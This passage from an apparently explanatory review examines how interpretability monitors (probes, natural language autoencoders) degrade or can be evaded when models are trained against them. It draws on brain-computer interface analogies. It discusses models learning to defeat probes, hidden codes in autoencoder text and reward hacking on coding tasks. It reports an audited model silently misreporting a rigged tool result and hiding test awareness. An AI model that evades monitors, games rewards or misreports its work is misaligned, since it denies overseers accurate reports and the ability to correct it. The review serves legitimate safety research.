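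The first step of the argument, that a penalty on y favours any change that lowers y, is hard to deny. The frozen harmfulness probes show how far a reading can improve without the behaviour improving. But whether developers lose the ability to monitor the model also depends on which changes are easiest to learn and whether developers have other ways to monitor it.

Neel Nanda defends research into training on model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. All training relies on an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so if good behaviour can accomplish the task, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the good behaviour is to learn. The probe has to be very robust if defeating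 it is the only way to do the task. Hallucinations may be a favourable case because retracting a doubtful claim is easy, but an honest solution could be much harder to find on a task where cheating is rewarded.

Nanda is most wary of updating the probe repeatedly. A model that defeats one frozen probe may still be readable with a new one, but defeating a long series of probes could teach it to represent things in ways that no probe of that kind can read. In the comments, one reader objected that each update carries the same risk as the last, so getting through one safely is no reason to refuse another. Nanda replied that continued updating pushes the model away from being readable by probes at all, and will eventually make it unreadable to them.

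The harmfulness and honesty experiments support half of this view. Updating made the technique more effective, as Nanda expected, but the loss of readability did not appear in any of the three models. However, the researchers changed the models only through small adapters and chose a stopping point where the models behaved well and their abilities were undamaged, so longer or stronger training could still produce the loss.

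Another commenter worried less about the research than about how companies would use it. The commenter thought a company that finds a technique useful will assume it is harmless until somebody proves otherwise, but believed the company should have to prove that it is harmless. Nanda replied that outsiders could readily do the research to show the harm. He also doubts there is much to protect at present, because he knows of no lie detector for language models that he trusts.

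Steven Byrnes studies how brain-like AI might be made safe. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) calls the argument against straightforward training on language models' internals "100% right", but defends a different design, modelled on the brain. People feel rewarded or distressed when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy or suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system must respond to particular activity inside a learned model of the world, in effect using a readout of beliefs to help set the reward.

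Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores and updates beliefs separately from desires. In his simplified model, beliefs are a list of numbers b, and the value of a plan is a weighted sum

v = w · b.

Prediction errors change b, while reward changes only w. A readout of b can therefore affect the reward without the reward changing b in ways that make the readout misleading. A language model has no such division, because training on a reward can change any of its weights.

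In a later correction, Byrnes noted that if a person already has two deceptive plans in mind and only one triggers the readout, reward will strengthen the other whenever it comes up. The separation stops reward from creating such a plan directly, but not from selecting one that already exists. A frozen copy gives similarly limited protection, because reward can't change the activations the probe reads but can still select among the texts the model writes.

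The brain-computer interface experiments suggest that the separation Byrnes describes may not hold throughout the brain. Monkeys rewarded for moving a cursor changed the same motor cortex activity that the decoder was reading, and within days a scrambled decoder had come to indicate their goals. Byrnes doesn't locate beliefs in motor cortex, so this doesn't refute him, but a designer would have to show that the separation holds for whatever the readout reads.

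### Keeping one measure untouched

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, proposes a condition that people on both sides could accept. Developers may train on some measures of good behaviour, as they already do, if they keep at least one other measure entirely for testing. This means "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either", as he is quoted in Aether Research's *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026). *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly, but tentatively, favours using some measures in training as long as developers choose deliberately which to reserve.

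The condition is harder to meet than it seems. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to the same layer of the same model, using labels from one classifier. A mistake in that classifier would probably affect all ten, even though they look fairly independent, with an average similarity of 0.25. Probes at another layer, or with labels from another source, would make a better reserve.

Even a very different measure can suffer. Aether Research trained Qwen3-8B on coding tasks where cheating was easy, and reduced its reward according to either a probe or a second language model that judged how suspicious its work looked. The researchers then checked the monitors that had taken no part in the training. They measured how well each one separated cheating from honest work by

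d′ = (average score for cheating − average score for honest work) / standard deviation of the scores.

A d′ of 0 means that the monitor can't tell honest work from dishonest work. Training against a probe made the language-model monitors worse, and training against a weak language-model monitor made the probes worse. Training against a strong language-model monitor tended to make the other monitors better. In one run, a strong monitor that the researchers had not trained against fell from a d′ of 3.75 to 1.25, equivalent to an AUC drop from 0.996 to 0.81, because honest work had begun to look suspicious too.

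The probes in this experiment read a frozen copy of the model, so they got worse because the model's writing changed, not because its activations did. The experiment used small samples, one model and one kind of task, and the researchers warn against relying on any single figure. They couldn't have predicted which monitors would get worse, and they recommend that anyone who depends on a reserved measure have evidence that their particular training leaves it intact.

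Developers also have to decide when to check the reserved monitor. The monitors that got worse mostly did so gradually, so checking several times during training would give earlier warning than a single check at the end. But if developers stop or adjust a run because of the reserved monitor's readings, it starts to influence the model, and each such decision makes it a less independent test.

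## Refitting a monitor when the model has changed

A developer with an outdated probe or dictionary has much the same choices as an engineer with an outdated BCI decoder. The developer can leave the readout fixed, refit it on new labels, transform the model's new activations to fit the readout, or let the readout change along with the model.

| Strategy | Example from BCIs | What it needs | Error it can't detect | Tried on language models? |
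|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the readout fixed | A monkey practising with one decoder for weeks | A user who learns to work through it, or a system that barely changes | Old activity that now goes with a different meaning | Yes, with old probes and SAEs on fine-tuned models |
| Refit it on new labels | Daily calibration, or PRI-T with inferred targets | Examples from the changed system with known answers | Mistakes that run consistently through the labels | Yes, with retrained probes |
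| Realign activity to it without labels | NoMAD | A recording from calibration, and similar behaviour then and now | A swap that leaves the distribution (and, for NoMAD, the dynamics) as it was | Rarely in this form |
| Let it change along with the system | Co-adaptation | Frequent updates, guided by labels or by an assumption about the goal | A gradual shift in what the output indicates | Yes, with probes updated during training and with stage-wise diffing |

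Realignment could be simpler in a language model. Ma and colleagues had to match whole distributions because nobody can reproduce the exact brain activity a monkey had during calibration. With language models, researchers can give the old and new models the same text, pair their activations token by token, and fit a transformation that maps each new activation to its old counterpart. In the contract and recipe example, where fine-tuning swapped two patterns, the transformation would swap them back, and the old labels would apply again.

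But pairing can hide a change in the model itself. Suppose a probe detects dishonesty, and fine-tuning makes the model dishonest about one subject. The old model was honest when it processed the same text, so a flexible enough transformation would map the new model's activations to the old model's, and the probe would keep giving low readings.

### Labels and feedback

Labels are easy to get in a BCI because the user wants the device to read him correctly. He aims at a target the computer has put on the screen, sees where the cursor goes, and corrects its path. Even when PRI-T isn't given the target, it can infer it from these corrections.

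A monitored model isn't optimized to be readable, and it gets no feedback from the probe. To refit a deception probe, a developer needs examples of the new model deceiving someone and a way to confirm that they are deception.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates three kinds of claim a monitor might make: claims about the conversation the model has processed, about the content of one activation, and about the model's whole computation, including anything it plans. Anyone with the transcript can check the first kind. Researchers could label the other two only if they already had the access to the model's knowledge that they hoped the monitor would give them.

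Some important properties, however, can be labeled using evidence from outside the model. The labels for the hallucination probes came from web searches, and a developer could check a new model's answers the same way and refit the probes. These labels identify false claims but not lies, since a model can be wrong without any sign of knowing it.

Researchers can also create labels by controlling the situation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. A different answer meant that the square had influenced the first one. In another test, the model had to look something up with a broken tool, so any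 result it reported was made up.

The first of these labels concerns the model's own processing and isn't in any transcript. Experiments can therefore label more than Denamganaï's division suggests, but each label applies only to the situation the researchers built.

### A readout that writes sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no labels for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic as a way of turning an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. An NLA has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and both start as copies of the model under study. That model stays frozen while the two parts learn, in steps like this:

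1. The verbalizer receives an activation h, inserted in a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and writes several descriptions of it.
2. The reconstructor sees only a description z and produces its own guess at the activation, R(z).
3. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to bring R(z) closer to h.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to good guesses.

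Both parts work to minimise

average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The researchers scale every activation to length 1. If R(z) also has length 1, the squared distance between it and the activation is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity. If one description leads to a guess with a similarity of 0.9 and another to a guess with 0.6, their errors are 0.2 and 0.8, and training favours the first.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first fine-tuned both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" as it processed snippets of text. This warm start alone explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80%. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing from straying too far from its starting style.

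### Whether the text could become a private code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor adapt to each other, much as a BCI user and a co-adapting decoder do, and their shared objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. For example, if the verbalizer writes "Tuesday" for recipes and "Wednesday" for contracts, and the reconstructor learns the same convention, the error is low but a human reader learns nothing. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while reconstruction improved.

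Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by altering the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing would destroy a code in the wording. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French each made reconstruction only slightly worse, and this effect didn't grow during training. Cutting the text to two or three sentences made reconstruction worse than the other changes did, but it also removed ordinary information.

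Denamganaï ran a similar check on a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrasing a description with a model not involved in the training did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with the description of a different activation. The paraphrasing model came from the same family as the verbalizer, so the two may phrase some things similarly.

These checks make a code in the wording unlikely, at least in the NLAs the researchers tested. They can't rule out a code made of claims, because a paraphrase keeps the claims. Anthropic's verbalizer, given a text about Korean historical records, named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. If that chronicle has come to stand for Korean history in general, it will still do so after the explanation is translated into French.

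Other researchers have since tested how well an NLA can reconstruct activations while making false claims. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with an ordinary warm start and one with a warm start on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. A judge model found 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, but only 0.7% of the second's. Claude's false descriptions still usually quoted the end of the text correctly, which may be enough to reconstruct much of an activation. Both NLAs were small and had little training data, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

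Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï tested this by using the reconstructor as a judge. The original description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat copies with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points.

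This second figure may be too pessimistic. Denamganaï treats the verbalizer's own description as the true one, but verbalizers often make false claims. If the original claim was wrong, both versions were false and there was no right answer, which would pull the result towards 50%.

Outside labels can help here too. Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA that had finished its usual 500 training steps another 50, in which a judge model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive. A judge can't check claims about the model's plans against the text, and it is unclear whether greater accuracy about the text makes those claims more accurate.

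More training on reconstruction doesn't reliably help either. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's era and how the model was solving a math problem, although reconstruction kept improving. Scores on the test with the misleading square didn't improve after the first 100 steps or with a better training method. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case refitting the readout wouldn't recover it.

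### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means. They trust themes more than details, and put more weight on a claim if it recurs across several tokens.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" made no difference. The researchers found the same early signs in five conversations with five different languages. They suspected that some training data paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language, and they searched for such data and found it. This is the most convincing result of the audit, because the existence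 of the faulty data doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are accurate.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

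The researchers also looked for signs of evaluation awareness, where the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token indicated that the model thought it was in a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced the suspicion. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations.

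A rule that needs only one hit in 50 is sensitive to rare mistakes. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. It can also miss suspicion that appears in only a small part of a transcript. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged.

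Nobody can check these readings against the model's true belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief. Strengthening or weakening an internal direction linked to testing moved the flagged share in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same in every one, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

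Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested. It might instead respond to artificial prompts or to the format of a benchmark, in which case the same changes would have affected it in the same way. They also worry that readers of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public announcement subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", may take the descriptions as testimony. They are right about belief, but the weaker finding is still useful, because a model's good behaviour in tests is less reassuring if its internal state differs between tests and real use.

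Anthropic has kept using NLAs in later audits. Bazzani and Mossing mention that the NLAs revealed signs of Claude Opus 4.8 reasoning about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's output.

### Signs that a readout is out of date

Refitting an NLA takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Even Anthropic doesn't necessarily train one for every version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions, but that they did not study this carefully. A developer who reuses a readout needs a warning when it stops being trustworthy, preferably before it misses something.

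BCI researchers have tried to get such a warning from neural activity alone. Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, call their method MINDFUL. It compares the last minute of activity with a reference recording from a time when the decoder worked well. If μ₁ and Σ₁ are the means and covariances of k measurements in the reference, and μ₂ and Σ₂ are those in the latest minute, the score is

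½ [tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) + (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₂⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁) − k + ln(det Σ₂ / det Σ₁)].

The score is the KL divergence between two normal distributions. For a single measurement with an initial variance of 1, the score is 0 if neither the mean nor the variance changes, 0.5 if only the mean shifts, by 1, and about 0.1 if only the variance doubles.

Pun and colleagues applied the score to recordings from T11 and T5, who had each steered a cursor with a fixed decoder, T11 over 142 days and T5 over 28. T11's cursor was off course by an average of 27 degrees in the first three months and 88 degrees later. The best version of the score used nine measurements summarising the neural activity and the decoder's output, and its correlation with the cursor's error was 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5. The researchers had built the reference from moments when the cursor was accurate, which required knowing the targets, but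 for T11 about 16 minutes of ordinary computer use also made a good reference.

The correlations rest on less data than they seem to. The researchers recalculated the score every second over a 60-second window, so neighbouring values share almost all their data. T5's result also comes from only six sessions. The researchers analysed the recordings afterwards and didn't use the score to trigger recalibration.

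In the four-target example, the quarter turn makes every movement go the wrong way but leaves the means and variances unchanged, so the score is ½(2 + 0 − 2 + 0) = 0 and doesn't detect the change. MINDFUL worked for T11 and T5 because, in their recordings, changes in the neurons' tuning also changed the distribution of activity, but reassociation can leave that distribution unchanged.

False alarms are also possible. Gaps in T11's wireless signal raised the score sharply, and an afternoon of scrolling down a page might do the same, because most of the movements would go in one direction. The score also reached 2.75 for T11 but only 0.9 for T5, so each user would need a separate threshold.

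Part of the signal may come from the user. Pun and colleagues suggest that people respond to a malfunctioning cursor by pushing harder or pausing, which makes their activity look less like the reference. The same statistic could be less sensitive for a language model, because it doesn't react to a failing probe.

For language models, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, use a measure that compares the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and token:

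activation shift = squared distance between the two activations / typical squared spread of the original model's activations.

The shift is 0 if fine-tuning did not change the activation, and 1 if it moved the activation about as far as neutral prompts typically differ from each other. The shift compares activations from the same text before and after fine-tuning, so it would detect the swap of contracts and recipes, which a comparison of distributions could miss.

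They tested this on copies of four models. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They passed the copies' activations through the original models' NLAs and measured the change in the fraction of variance explained (FVE). The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE over 20 copies of each model.

| Original model | Shift, neutral prompts | Shift, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, prompts about the secret |
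|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The shift was about three to five times as large on prompts related to what the copy had learned as on neutral text. A developer who checks an old readout only on neutral text could therefore miss most of the change. When looking for a hidden behaviour, the developer may not know which prompts would bring it out.

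The size of the shift didn't reliably predict how much reconstruction would worsen. Gemma-3-27B shifted a lot, but its reconstruction worsened only slightly, and Qwen's improved. The old NLA did become unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. Improvements in FVE are hard to interpret because Blasi Núñez and colleagues divided every error by the spread of the original model's activations. A copy whose activations had become more uniform could therefore score better even if the NLA described them no better.

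A more direct test is whether the old verbalizer still writes something correct. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the original verbalizers on twelve copies of this kind, three from each of the four models. The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions. At positions where the three copies of a model had processed identical text, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8%. Llama's copies were among the twelve, so a verbalizer could still be useful on a model whose activations it reconstructed less well.

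Reusing an old verbalizer even had an advantage here, because a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model might produce the secret from its own weights. The original verbalizers had never learned the words, and the text was the same for all three copies, so the difference must have come from the activations.

The secret words were labels that the researchers had planted. A developer could do something similar by keeping a small set of cases with known answers and running the readout on them after every update. If the readout measures a property of the text, such as whether it contains legal language, a changed reading on the same text means the readout has gone wrong. But when it measures a property of the model, such as dishonesty, a changed reading could also mean that the model has become less honest, and the developer can find out which only by getting a fresh label from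 the new model's behaviour.

The cases can also go out of date. Qwen3-8B was poor at identifying an essay writer's native language from the text but did better when given descriptions of its own activations. Bazzani and Mossing could therefore use the task to test whether an NLA reveals knowledge the model can't report. Claude Opus 4.8 is much better at the task from the text alone, so there is little such knowledge left for an NLA to reveal.
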